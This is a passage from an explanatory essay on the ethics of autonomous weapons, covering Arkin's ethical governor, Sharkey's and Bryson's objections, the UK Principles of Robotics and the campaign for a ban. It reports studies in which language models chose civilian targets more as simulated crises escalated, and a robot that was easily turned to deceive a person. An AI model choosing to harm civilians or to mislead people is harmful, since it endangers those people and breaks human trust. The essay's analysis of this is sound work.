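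Arkin and colleagues said these numbers were arbitrary and that nobody should use them on a real mission. But an army that wanted an adaptor would have to choose some numbers, and its officers would have to state how many civilian deaths count as much as one ruined building.

"Guilt" here is only the name of a variable, and Arkin and colleagues wrote that it does not imply that the robot feels anything. The adaptor switches off bombs, much as a circuit breaker cuts the power, whereas a guilty person understands that he has wronged somebody and may apologise or try to make amends. In Arkin's earlier survey, 49% of respondents thought guilt would be useful in a military robot, though some may have had human guilt in mind.

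People can also learn from guilt. Arkin's team planned a component that would study what went wrong after a mission and perhaps add new prohibitions, but had not built it. The adaptor also relies on the robot or nearby troops to notice the harm, so its guilt value does not change if the civilians are under rubble and nobody looks.

Arkin and colleagues replied that a robot which can stop using its weapons after an unexpected result is better than one which can't. This is true even if target identification never becomes reliable. It supports adding an adaptor to any armed robot, but it doesn't justify letting the robot choose its own targets.

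### Telling civilians from combatants

Noel Sharkey objects that no sensor can tell civilians from combatants. If he is right, the hard part is identifying people, which happens outside the governor, and even a governor that applies the law carefully would lack the facts it needs.

A high certainty score does not solve this. Suppose a robot watches 1,000 people in a town, 20 of whom are fighters, and its software classifies 95% of each group correctly. It will label 19 of the fighters as combatants, along with 49 of the civilians. Nearly three-quarters of the people it marks as targets are civilians, because civilians far outnumber fighters in the town.

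Part of Arkin's reply is his hope that robots will have better sensors and more information than soldiers do. The other part is already in the design, since the robot holds its fire below the threshold and can look for more evidence instead of "shooting first and asking questions later".

A high enough threshold could protect the people in the town, but the robot would then rarely fire, and the army that had paid for it would want it to be useful. Since people set the threshold for each mission, a commander could lower it whenever the robot held its fire too often. Better sensors would help the robot detect a hidden rifle, but they would help much less when sensors can't measure the difference between a civilian and a fighter. The resident who carries shells to the mortar crew may look just like a neighbour carrying bread to his family, and a soldier would also need to know something about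 the street to tell them apart.

Sharkey adds that there is no definition of "civilian" that a programmer could turn into code. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian as anybody who is not a combatant, and requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if in doubt. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, but the protocol does not list the acts that count. The governor's logic does not resolve this problem, and represents the whole question as one true-or-false statement, "the target is identified".

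Arkin and colleagues thought that simple logic would be enough because the laws of war state "relatively clearly" what they require and forbid. The two sides disagree mainly about this, and whether simple logic is enough depends on the law in question. A ban on attacks within a certain distance of a known hospital is easy to program. But a hospital can lose its protection, usually only after a warning, if the enemy uses it to attack, and the software would have to recognise such use. A designer could leave the exception out, as the demonstrations did. The robot would then be stricter than the law, which is safer for the patients but gives the enemy a reason to place weapons in the hospital.

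Arkin wants to keep the robots away from civilians, which would reduce the difficulty. The objection about perception is much weaker in an empty desert or on the open sea than in a war against insurgents.

### Weighing lives against military advantage

Sharkey also argues that proportionality is a judgement rather than a calculation. The governor calculates only after people have made that judgement. In the convoy demonstration, somebody had already decided that a small convoy rates a 2 and that a rating of 2 permits low collateral damage. If an officer raised the rating to 5, the table would no longer protect the people in the apartment building, though a separate prohibition would still cover the hospital.

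Armies already do something similar without robots. US military doctrine uses a number called the noncombatant casualty value. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted it to measure how much civilian harm AI models will tolerate. If commanders may set such limits for human pilots, there seems to be no reason a machine should not apply them too.

But a pilot can notice that the limit no longer fits the situation. Suppose a commander rates a convoy at 4 because he believes it carries the enemy's general. If the general leaves in another car, the convoy is worth much less, and a human crew who saw this might call headquarters. The governor would reduce the rating only if a person changed it in time, or if a programmer had foreseen the case and the robot's sensors could recognise the general. Sharkey's objection is therefore stronger against a robot that operates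 for days without contact than against one whose ratings an officer has just checked.

### What no program can work out

Some critics have looked for limits that better engineering could not remove. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) use Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. They construct a situation in which a robot has two options and one is clearly better, but which one depends on whether a certain program stops. No software can make the right choice in every situation of that kind.

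They admit that their case is artificial. A soldier in the same position could not work out the answer either, so the proof does little to show that people should make these decisions instead of machines. Unlike their robot, the governor can also refuse to attack. A robot can be safe without solving every moral problem, provided that doing nothing is acceptable when it can't find an answer.

Doing nothing is not always acceptable, however. An enemy gunner might be firing from a cemetery at a column of refugees. In Arkin's design, prohibitions always override obligations. This rule resolves any conflict between them, but here the software would let the gunner keep firing because it is prohibited from attacking the cemetery. A human soldier might decide that the refugees matter more than the graves, and the law might well allow him to shoot.

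### How easily an ethical robot becomes an unethical one

Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield raised a more practical problem in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018). Their robot's software predicted how its possible actions would affect a person and chose the action that helped. In a guessing game, the robot helped the person find the prize. After small changes to how the software valued the results, the same robot competed with the person for the prize or deliberately misled them.

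They concluded that this is hard to avoid, because a robot needs the same knowledge to help people as to harm them. A robot that can predict what would be good for somebody can also predict what would be bad, and a programmer only has to reverse which outcome it prefers. They still supported research on ethical robots, but thought that engineering could not prevent misuse and that laws and institutions would have to.

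The experiment involved a game, not weapons, but the governor has the same weakness. Somebody could change "Prohibition" to "Obligation" in the record that protects cultural property, and being near a mosque would then count as a reason to fire. Less drastically, an officer could set the record to inactive or rate every target 5.

Arkin's design requires two keys to change the laws of war programmed into a robot, which makes it harder for one angry or careless person to change them. But it would not stop an army whose leaders want the change, because the army holds both keys. Such an army could alter a thousand robots with one update, whereas it would have to persuade or frighten a thousand soldiers. Arkin answered that removing the limits would be a war crime. Vanderelst and Winfield would presumably agree that the protection has to come from the law, but then civilians depend on the courts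 at least as much as on the governor.

### Tests of current AI models

Arkin's team wrote rules by hand for a program that could only apply those rules. Armies are now interested in large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These models learn from enormous amounts of text and can discuss the Geneva Conventions fluently. Researchers have begun to test whether they also follow the laws of war when choosing targets.

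Drinkall, at the University of Oxford, had three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1) act for countries in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. Each crisis lasted several turns, and the models picked actions from a catalogue. All three broke the rule of distinction by choosing civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini averaged 0.90.

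The models also accepted more civilian harm as a crisis went on. Drinkall's average score for expected civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. This weakens the hope that machines will stay calm under pressure, because the models' choices became harsher, as an angry soldier's might, even though the models presumably felt no anger.

These figures support only limited conclusions. The models were commercial ones not adapted for military use, and newer models have replaced them. Drinkall does not claim to predict how a military version would behave, or that each crisis has one correct answer. The models were also running a country's campaign, which is a different job from deciding whether to shoot at a figure on a roof.

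*WARBENCH* (2026) covers more models and is closer to real fighting. It tested nine leading models on 136 tactical scenarios taken from wars since 1945 and reported "severe and systemic capability gaps". It also warned that a model that does well in a data centre with perfect information may fail on the smaller computers that troops use in combat. A robot that has lost contact with its base would have to rely on such a computer.

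Both test language models as military decision-makers, so they do little to answer Sharkey's question about sensors. No public test from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how well a machine tells civilians from combatants on a real battlefield. An army would struggle to run such a test because someone would have to know for certain who each person was.

Drinkall's results suggest a use for something like the governor. If the catalogue of actions labels a target as civilian, a simple prohibition could block the strike whatever the language model proposed, and could have prevented most of the breaches he counted. The protection would be much weaker if an army let the same language model write the labels.

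## Robots as tools for which people answer

Joanna Bryson thinks that people who speak of ethical robots misdescribe the machine. In her view, a robot that checks a rule before it fires is still a tool, and the people who build, buy and deploy it answer for what it does. She objects to the claim that a robot could ever be responsible for its actions. She doesn't object to the funding of Arkin's work, since she has taken money from the US military herself.

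### Who chooses a robot's goals

Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, began with the point that people design, manufacture, own and operate robots. They also choose, however indirectly, what the robots try to do. An engineer may write a robot's goals herself, specify how its intelligence works, or specify only how it will learn. In every case, the robot exists only because somebody deliberately decided to make it.

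Bryson (2015), in *robots are more like novels than children*, rejected the comparison some people make between building a robot and having a child, arguing that parents do not make children in the sense that engineers make robots. Evolution settled most of what a child can be long before the parents decided to have one. Engineers choose what a robot is like, as a novelist chooses what her characters are like, and even a robot's random behavior is there because someone chose to include it.

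Bryson therefore applies the same rule to robots as to other tools. If a driver reverses a forklift into a colleague, the driver is usually at fault, but if the brakes failed because they were poorly made, the fault may lie with the company that built the forklift.

Bryson (2016) later gave a more careful version of the argument in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*. She argued that people have to decide whether robots are moral agents and cannot discover it, because people write both the software and the moral code. She did not claim that a machine could never be a moral agent. She proposed that an action is moral if the agent has more than one option, its society prefers one of them, and the agent can recognise the preferred option and act on that knowledge. A dog that has learned not to steal food can behave well or badly by this definition.

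She accepted that engineers can program a machine to recognise acceptable actions. But she thought a bad action would be the machine's own only if its makers had obscured its workings so thoroughly that nobody could predict what it would do, and people could control it only by rewarding and punishing it. She saw no good reason to build such a machine. She also did not think that surprising behaviour excuses a designer. If a dog or a car kills a child, the owner may be guilty of negligence or manslaughter, though not of murder.

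Punishing a robot would be pointless. Engineers build good AI systems out of separate modules, so they could remove whichever one registered the pain, which they can't do with a human prisoner's dislike of prison.

### Abu Ghraib and the cash machine

Georgia Tech had mentioned Abu Ghraib when it promised more humane robots, but Bryson thought that blaming a robot would be like blaming the privates at the prison for being "bad apples". Some may well have been worse than others, but ultimate responsibility lay with the chain of command that had created the conditions they worked in. An army has even less excuse for blaming a robot, since it owns the robot and decides how to set it up.

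She also asked why anyone expects moral agency from an autonomous mobile gun but not from a cash machine or a dishwasher. Shooting is more dangerous than cleaning, she wrote, but "that doesn't make guns more moral agents than sponges". The gun does have a harder job, because it has to identify combatants while a cash machine only compares numbers. That difficulty is a good reason to worry about the gun but not to hold it responsible, just as the difficulty of chess doesn't make a chess program responsible for its moves.

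Bryson expected the practice of blaming robots to spread. Aircraft began with engineers and hobbyists, were used in war, and then became a civilian industry. She warned that if people let robots bear responsibility on foreign battlefields, they would soon face the same problem with robots in police forces and post offices. Arkin also expected his work to have civilian uses. He told Robohub that he believed the framework he had designed for lethal robots could govern service robots, such as those that care for people. But using the same software in civilian robots would not necessarily spread confusion about who is to blame.

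Her own example from civilian life was an unstaffed railway station. The ticket machines usually work well, and may serve customers in more languages than a clerk could. But if the train fails to stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or to call a taxi so that a passenger can catch a flight. The company now has to provide only what its machine can, rather than what a reasonable person could, and it decides how much to spend on the machine. This is a fair complaint about automation, but it is weak support for her argument about moral language. Passengers lose this help because there is no clerk, and none of them thinks that the ticket machine has a duty to call a taxi.

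In 2016, the European Parliament suggested that the law might sometimes treat an AI system as responsible for itself. Bryson and two law professors replied that this would create the perfect shell company, one that exists on paper to hide the people behind it. They argued that treating ordinary companies as persons, as the law already does, works only because courts can hold the people inside them to account. The proposal shows that the idea of a responsible machine had reached civilian law, although it may not have come from military work.

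### The UK Principles of Robotics

In September 2010, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, both British, held a retreat on robotics. The participants wrote five rules, which EPSRC published online in April 2011. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) is the formal version. Its fourteen authors include the philosopher of AI Margaret Boden, the lawyer Lilian Edwards, and Alan Winfield, who later showed how easily an ethical robot can become an unethical one.

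Nobody had asked the participants for rules, but the academics wanted something to show for their time, Bryson (2016) recalled in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*. The officials feared that the public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and they wanted the press to pay more attention to safety and less to frightening stories. The team behind the US Navy's report had also worried about such a rejection. According to Bryson, it was the participants who insisted that robots are not responsible parties and that nobody should deceive users about what robots can do.

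The first three rules are corrections of Asimov's laws:

| Rule for people | Asimov's law for robots |
|---|---|
| Do not design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security | Do not injure a human being |
| Design and operate robots to comply with existing law and basic rights, including privacy | Obey human orders |
| Design robots to be safe and secure, like other products | Protect yourself |
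| Do not use the illusion of feelings to exploit vulnerable users | None |
| Make it possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot | None |

Boden and colleagues thought Asimov should have addressed his laws to the people who design and use robots, because they are the ones who can obey a law. The change is clearest in the third rule, which protects people from the robot, whereas Asimov's third law has the robot protect itself. The group considered a phrase that would have let owners build in "self defence", such as electric shocks for thieves, but removed it.

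For the fifth rule, they suggested a register like the one for cars, so that somebody hurt by a robot could look up its keeper. The victim would then know where to start, although the designer and the user can share liability with the keeper.

The exception in the first rule was a compromise. Bryson wrote that most of the people present wanted, for pacifist reasons, to rule out robots as tools for killing. But armies already had armed robots, and the group decided that nobody would take the rules seriously if the first one was plainly untrue. She added that Britain was the world's sixth-largest arms dealer in 2014. The compromise still keeps armed robots out of civilian life, including policing. In 2023 she justified this by arguing that police may kill only in self-defence and that a robot has no self to defend. This argument is incomplete, because police in many countries may also shoot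 to save somebody else, and a robot could do that.

The exception also covers the robots Arkin was designing. An army that relied on the exception would still have to follow the other rules by building the robot to comply with the law and making clear who is responsible for it. An engineer could reasonably read the second rule as calling for something like the ethical governor.

Boden and colleagues called the rules, which are not law, "a living document" meant to inform debate, though a British standard on the ethical design of robots later took them up. Bryson sees the AI principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed in 2019 as an improved version of the five rules. The OECD replaced the rule about weapons with one about human wellbeing.

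### How far Bryson and Arkin disagree

Arkin agrees with Bryson on the point that matters most to her, that robots are not responsible for what they do. "The robot is off the hook regarding responsibility," he wrote in 2007, a line that St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018) quote in *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, concluded that responsibility returns to the people who designed, deployed and commanded the robot, because they controlled its beliefs.

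Arkin designed software to keep people responsible. Before a mission, a program called the responsibility advisor asks the operator to confirm that he has had the right training, and shows him any prohibitions that have changed since that training. He must then tick a box to accept each obligation that could make the robot fire. The program also shows him how experts in ethics judged similar past missions. The mission can go ahead only after a final authorisation. Arkin and his colleagues also assigned responsibility to whoever writes the rules of engagement and whoever translates them into code.

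The advisor could still repeat what Bryson objected to at Abu Ghraib, with the operator in place of the private. A sergeant ticks thirty boxes before dawn, the robot kills a family, and the army has a record showing that the sergeant accepted responsibility. His signature says nothing about the general who wanted the robot or the company that tested it badly. The record helps only if investigators also look further up. (Arkin and colleagues said it would be naive to think that the advisor would solve every problem of responsibility.)

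There is also little disagreement about the rules inside the machine. Bryson wanted people to talk about "machines operated correctly within the limits we set for them", and the ethical governor is a set of such limits. A machine can have built-in limits and still be a tool, like a lift that does not move when overloaded.

Arkin's language clearly differs from that of people who describe robots as tools. In the abstract of his 2007 report, reproduced in FoAM's *robot ethics*, he promised a way to advise operators of their "ultimate responsibility". But in the conclusion, which Schneier quotes, he called his work "the beginnings of an ethical robotic warfighter". He told Communications of the ACM that the military trains its troops to obey the laws of war and its robotic hardware "must do the same". Unlike a soldier, whom a court can convict for breaking those laws, hardware that fails to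 follow them merely malfunctions.

Arkin and colleagues asked whether a robot has a right, or even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order. They answered with "an unequivocal yes", because soldiers are bound to obey only lawful orders. Bryson could say instead that the same robot's software blocks any attack that breaks a stored rule. The code would be the same under either description, but "refuse" suggests that the robot is standing up to its commander, when it is carrying out instructions that other people gave it earlier.

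Bryson and Arkin may also disagree in practice. Bryson wrote that however much sensing and logic engineers put into weapons, people can never ethically give up responsibility for directing the taking of lives. Arkin could agree if she meant only that some person must answer for the robot's choices, but his autonomous robot is unacceptable if she meant that a person must choose every target. Her argument about tools supports the first reading. It does not establish that a person must choose every target, because people can be fully responsible for a machine that picks its own.

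### Whether the language shifts blame

Much of Bryson's case against Arkin therefore depends on the prediction that if people say robots make ethical decisions, governments and companies will use the robots to escape blame. Bryson feared that citizens might be fooled into blaming a robot rather than a politician for unnecessary deaths in war.

In 2010 she wrote that funding for ethical battlefield robots had already demonstrated the problem. The funding shows that researchers and officials used the language of ethical robots, but not that anyone escaped blame as a result, and she gave no case of a commander or minister doing so. The language in the US Navy's report is closer to what a defence lawyer could use. Lin and colleagues included a section on "Robots as Legal Quasi-Agents" and another on diminished responsibility, although they regarded the robots of 2008 as tools.

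Arkin's opinion survey for the Army gives mixed evidence. Respondents blamed the robot more when it was autonomous, but they also blamed senior officers, politicians and designers more, so blaming the robot evidently did not excuse people. The survey varied the robot's autonomy but not how it was described, so it can't isolate the effect of the language. Respondents also had nothing to gain from blaming a machine.

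A later Army document is evidence against the prediction. St Amant and colleagues, at the US Army Research Laboratory, had read Arkin and other writers on machine ethics. They imagined a convoy with driverless trucks travelling from Kuwait into Iraq. The convoy has orders to stop only in an emergency because insurgents may ambush it. A young man steps into the road and a driverless truck hits him. St Amant and colleagues thought it "senseless" to hold the truck morally responsible.

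They looked instead at the people who had planned the operation, built and checked the truck, or designed the training and procedures for working with it. If the engineers knew that the sensors could miss a pedestrian and didn't tell the commander, they share the responsibility. If a sudden sandstorm that nobody could have foreseen blinded the truck, perhaps nobody is responsible.

They reached Bryson's conclusion partly for the same reason as she did, that nobody can really hold a robot accountable. A robot does not care what happens to it. It is also hard to say which robot committed an act when engineers can copy its software into a hundred other trucks or replace it with a new version the next day. But they were writing about an imaginary accident, in a technical note with the usual warning that it does not state the Army's position. Officers investigating a real death might find it more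 convenient to blame a faulty robot.

St Amant and colleagues thought that people in civilian life assign responsibility to robots carelessly. They mentioned drivers of partly self-driving cars who stop watching the road, perhaps because they do not know the car's limits or their own responsibility. This can happen without anyone calling the car ethical. Bellaby similarly argues in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* that the complexity of weapons that use machine learning makes them seem to decide for themselves, though they are not full ethical agents. He says this creates the illusion that their operators are protected from responsibility. If he is right, more careful language would help but would not be enough to dispel the illusion.

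Boddington (2016) wrote in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, a commentary on the UK rules, that people need to understand how replacing human agency with robots may affect who gets the blame. An experiment could test whether wording affects blame. Researchers could give each military lawyer one of two reports of the same unlawful killing, one saying the robot "decided" that the target was lawful and the other saying the software "failed to block" the attack. If the lawyers who read the first report blamed the commander less, Bryson would have the evidence she needs.

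### The word "slaves"

Bryson's choice of title obscured her argument. She explained in the chapter that by "slaves" she meant "servants you own". She had assumed everyone agrees that no human may be a slave, so the word would make it obvious that robots are not human. In *clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) admitted that nobody can use the word without bringing in its human history, and said she had stopped using the phrase in talks.

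The word "slave" also works against Bryson's argument. Slavery was wrong because slaves were people. Roman law treated them as more than things but not quite as persons, and Bryson wants to deny robots this in-between status. A reader who takes the metaphor seriously will ask whether the robots are being wronged. Bryson answers that owning anything like a person would be wrong, so nobody should build a robot that is like a person. She would not let anyone own the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*, which she regards as modified clones, not robots.

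Another objection is that treating robots as slaves could harm their owners. Markoff (2015), in *Our Masters, Slaves or Partners?*, recalled Hegel's remark that slavery dehumanises the master as well as the slave. Somebody who spends all day ordering about a machine that talks like a person might start to treat people the same way. Bryson called a related worry, that mistreating humanlike things makes people treat humans worse, the best argument she knew against her position. Her answer relied on the fourth British rule, since people who can find out how a robot works should not mistake it for a person. But her experience with Cog suggests that the facts about a robot do not always change people's minds. None of this matters much for a weapon, and calling a weapon a tool avoids the problem.

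### Robots as limited moral agents

In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, Sullins argued that the tool model is too simple. His main example was a guide dog. People breed and train guide dogs for a purpose, so he counted them as a kind of technology. But when a guide dog leads a blind person safely across a road, people praise the dog as well as its trainer. He thought some robots were already more like a guide dog than a hammer, although none was as capable as the dog.

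Sullins proposed three tests for whether a robot is a moral agent. First, no other agent may be directly controlling the robot, which rules out remote-controlled drones. Second, its behaviour must be so complex that people can make sense of it only by supposing that the robot intends good or harm. Third, making sense of its behaviour must also require supposing that it has a responsibility to somebody, as a nurse has to a patient. The robot does not need to be conscious or have free will, because nobody can prove that humans have free will either. A robot nurse that passed all three tests would be a moral agent without being a person.

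Arkin objected that this "unnecessarily complicates" the question of who is responsible for immoral actions, a position close to Bryson's. Sullins replied that it would be some time before anyone met a machine that was a moral equal. Until then, he said, people should treat robots in war and policing much as they treat guard dogs, with most of the praise or blame going to the owners and operators. The two views therefore differ little in practice for the weapons Arkin had in mind.

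The outcome of the tests also depends on who applies them. A patient may have to suppose that the robot nurse intends to help her, while an engineer with access to its program can explain the same behaviour without mentioning intentions. Sullins accepted that a robot could be an agent at one level of description and not at another. That may be harmless in philosophy, but a court has to decide whether the robot was responsible. The company that built the nurse would presumably prefer the patient's description, because it could shift responsibility to the robot.

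Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, objected that the British rules were written with too much confidence about what future robots will be like. Bryson had already said that the rules are advice about robots that people make and sell, and do not settle what is possible. This is a good defence, because people can rewrite the rules if robots change.

Her confidence about machines that learn is harder to defend. She thought even a trained neural network leaves its makers' responsibility clear, because engineers understand the general principles by which it learns. But a commander can know those principles and still not know whether a particular weapon will mistake a wedding party for fighters. Arkin and colleagues more cautiously kept this kind of learning out of the robot's ethical components and allowed the rules to change only between missions, after somebody had explained the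 changes to the operator.

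## The case against letting machines decide to kill

Some critics would object even to an autonomous weapon that killed fewer civilians than soldiers do and whose owners answered for every mistake. They believe that a person must make the decision to kill, however well a machine could make it. They give several independent reasons.

### How the objection became organised

In September 2009, Noel Sharkey, Jürgen Altmann, Robert Sparrow and Peter Asaro founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They declared that machines should not be allowed to decide to kill people and wanted governments to discuss limits on armed robots.

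In November 2012 a much larger organisation, Human Rights Watch, took up the cause by publishing *Losing Humanity* with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. *Losing Humanity* called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which no one had yet built. Much of its case concerned whether machines could apply the laws of war and who would answer for their mistakes. The two groups also examined Arkin's ethical governor and were not persuaded by it.

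Two days later the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons. It requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive bans nothing outright, and the department decides what level of judgment is appropriate.

Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013. The following month Christof Heyns, who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, asked governments to suspend work on autonomous weapons until they had agreed on rules. The campaign now has more than 300 member organisations, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

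### Whether death by machine violates dignity

Asaro set out his argument in 2012 in the Red Cross's journal. He compared killing in war with the work of a court. Even if a program convicted guilty people more reliably than juries do, a defendant could still complain that no human being had considered his case. In Asaro's view, a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether it is justified, however accurate the machine is. Heyns and others added that the machine reduces its victim to an object, a set of sensor readings that match a profile.

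A landmine also kills without anybody considering the victim. Someone who agrees with Asaro can reply that mines are wrong for the same reason. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines gives this dignity argument little support, although it draws a similar line by banning mines that the victim sets off but allowing those that a watching soldier detonates. Governments wanted the treaty mainly because mines kill farmers and children, often years after a war has ended, and a robot that reliably spared civilians would not have this fault.

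Missiles are a harder case for Asaro. A crew that fires a cruise missile at an enemy headquarters does not know everyone in the building, and nobody has individually considered a cook who works there, for example. If dignity requires a person to consider each victim, it rules out most bombing and artillery as well as robots. If it requires only that a person judge whether an attack on this place at this time is justified, the missile strike meets the requirement. An autonomous drone that a commander sends to attack a column of tanks for ten minutes might meet it too.

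Autonomy does change how much the person knows. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the user of an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, contrasts this with a bullet, whose path is predictable. The clearest example of killing that nobody has considered is a drone that spends a week over a city looking for men who match a profile. Dignity is therefore a better reason for limiting how long and how widely a weapon may search than for banning every weapon that meets the usual definition of autonomy.

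The argument from dignity is also no reason to stop a machine from shooting at another machine. *Warfare*, a 2026 encyclopedia entry, counts the Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence as fully autonomous because their crews can hardly keep up with them, but shooting down a rocket violates no one's dignity. The ICRC wants to ban only autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and to restrict the rest. Its position is surprisingly close to that of Canning, the Navy engineer who wanted robots to target weapons and not people.

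Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that most residents of a town under attack would presumably choose robots over human soldiers, if Arkin is right that robots would wrongly kill fewer civilians. Being killed by a human is not always dignified either. In 2007, American soldiers killed four unarmed detainees near Baghdad.

One reply is that societies refuse to do some things, such as torture, even when they expect a benefit. A more practical reply is that armies could give the robot's sensors to a person and let him decide. If that saved as many lives, protecting dignity would not mean more civilian deaths. But if the machine saved more lives alone, people who hold this view would have to accept some extra deaths, and they rarely say how many.

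Peter Maurer, then president of the ICRC, worried instead in 2021 about what happens to a society that lets sensors and software replace "human decisions about life and death" (The Seattle Times, *Killer robots aren't science fiction; a push to ban them is growing*). On this view, the harm is to a society in which nobody has to face the decision to kill, so it doesn't matter what the victims would have preferred. This view is hard to argue about. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calls it "morally repugnant" for machines to decide to take a human life. Many people share her reaction, but people have also felt revulsion at things that turned out to be harmless.

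### Whether the decision needs someone who can refuse

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic argued in 2021 that robots lack compassion and mercy and "cannot understand the inherent worth of human life". Mercy matters because the laws of war permit soldiers to kill enemy combatants but seldom require it. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a chance to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot because he now saw the man as a fellow creature rather than a fascist.

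Arkin's governor would stop a robot from firing at that man unless an order covered him. If the order was to attack every enemy soldier in the trench, the robot would shoot, and nobody would have a chance to reconsider.

The same freedom lets soldiers kill out of anger, which is why Arkin wanted to take emotion out of the decision. Nobody knows whether mercy or anger makes the larger difference, because the surveys of American troops in Iraq measured mistreatment and there is no count of the enemies soldiers chose to spare. An engineer could also program some mercy into a robot, for instance by forbidding it to shoot anyone who is running away. That rule would protect the man Orwell chose not to shoot, but also a messenger running to call in artillery.

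The ability to refuse matters most when a government turns its army on its own people. Human Rights Watch warned in 2012 that a dictator with robots would not have to fear that his troops might change sides. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, the commandos of the KGB's Alfa unit did not carry out an order to storm the Russian parliament building, an order that machines would presumably have followed.

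Better engineering does not answer this objection, since a more obedient and capable robot would be more useful to the dictator. Arkin's governor would not help, because the government that owned the robot could change the robot's rules. Remote-controlled drones are less dangerous in this respect because each one still needs an operator, who might refuse. The argument from refusal is therefore probably the best argument for keeping people in the decision, although it applies more to massacres and coups than to battles between armies.

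Bryson's view of robots as tools suggests another reply, that the commander who sends the machine decides to kill, not the machine, and he understands what killing means. This reply works for the ten-minute attack on the tanks but less well for the week over the city, because a commander can't show mercy to people he doesn't know about.

A person in the loop may not help much either. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) describes the fear that operators will come to approve a computer's suggestions automatically. It mentions Lavender and The Gospel, two systems that the Israeli army reportedly used to identify targets in Gaza. They only suggest targets, so they are not autonomous weapons. But an officer who approves one name after another without time to check them shows no more mercy than a machine would. A rule that requires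 only human approval would let such attacks continue. The officer would also need time, information and real freedom to refuse.

### Whether robots make wars easier to start

Canning and Dabringer wrote that "robots have no life to lose." A government that sends soldiers to war expects some of them to die, and voters may punish it for those deaths. If robots fight instead, one of the main political risks of going to war shrinks. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons lists "lowering the threshold for and escalation of conflicts" among its concerns, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

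This argument would also apply to body armour and field hospitals, which keep soldiers alive, but nobody wants to abolish those to make presidents more cautious. A remote-controlled drone protects its operator almost completely. The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that commanders have a duty to use such drones where they work as well as crewed aircraft, because it is wrong to order people to take deadly risks for no good reason.

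Autonomy adds further risks, though. Remote-controlled drones need trained operators, which limits how many an army can use at once. Autonomous weapons remove that limit, and campaigners expect them to spread quickly because they are fairly cheap to make. Machines on two sides could also react to each other faster than any leader could step in and start a fight nobody had chosen, a risk that body armour doesn't create. These objections are narrower than the general complaint about making war easier, but they are specifically about autonomy.

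There is little evidence on how much the threshold falls. The United States used armed drones in Pakistan, where sending troops would have been much harder politically. Without drones it might have done nothing, or it might have sent bombers and killed more people.

Robots don't always keep soldiers out of danger. Canning and Dabringer passed on reports of soldiers who took excessive risks under fire to rescue their robots. One commander wrote a letter of condolence to the manufacturer of a destroyed robot.

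Making every war hard to start may also be a mistake. After 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in 1993, the US government was very reluctant to intervene in the Rwandan genocide the next year. If robots had allowed it to intervene with less risk to American soldiers, they might have saved many lives. The lower threshold for war is an argument against robots only if governments start wars they shouldn't more often than they stay out of wars they should fight. That is a plausible judgement about governments, but people who agree about robots may disagree about it.

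### Whether ethical robots make autonomous weapons acceptable

In 2007 Sharkey suspected that defence organisations would use ethicists as cover. Critics of ethical robots complain more broadly that the promise of a lawful robot helps governments defend weapons that have no such safeguards. A minister can argue that a ban would lead to more civilian deaths because robots will soon behave better than soldiers, and the army can then buy a cheaper weapon without an ethical governor.

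Governments have used the first half of that argument. In 2018 the United States submitted a paper on the humanitarian benefits of autonomous technology to the treaty talks in Geneva. One benefit it listed was that robots could reduce the need to fire at once in self-defence, as Arkin had also argued. This reasoning did not depend on anyone having built Arkin's governor.

The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* suggests that autonomous weapons may be more transparent than soldiers. It supports this with figures on how many troops would not report a comrade, which match those from the 2006 survey in Iraq. The figures are still being used to favour robots twenty years later, although nobody has measured how the robots themselves behave.

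But officials were optimistic about robots before Arkin had an Army grant. The same entry quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who said in 2005 that robots don't get hungry or afraid. "Will they do a better job than humans? Yes," he said. The armed forces wanted these weapons for ordinary military reasons, and would probably have wanted them without ethical software. Arkin supports a moratorium on deployment until the robots are good enough, which someone selling the weapons would be unlikely to do.

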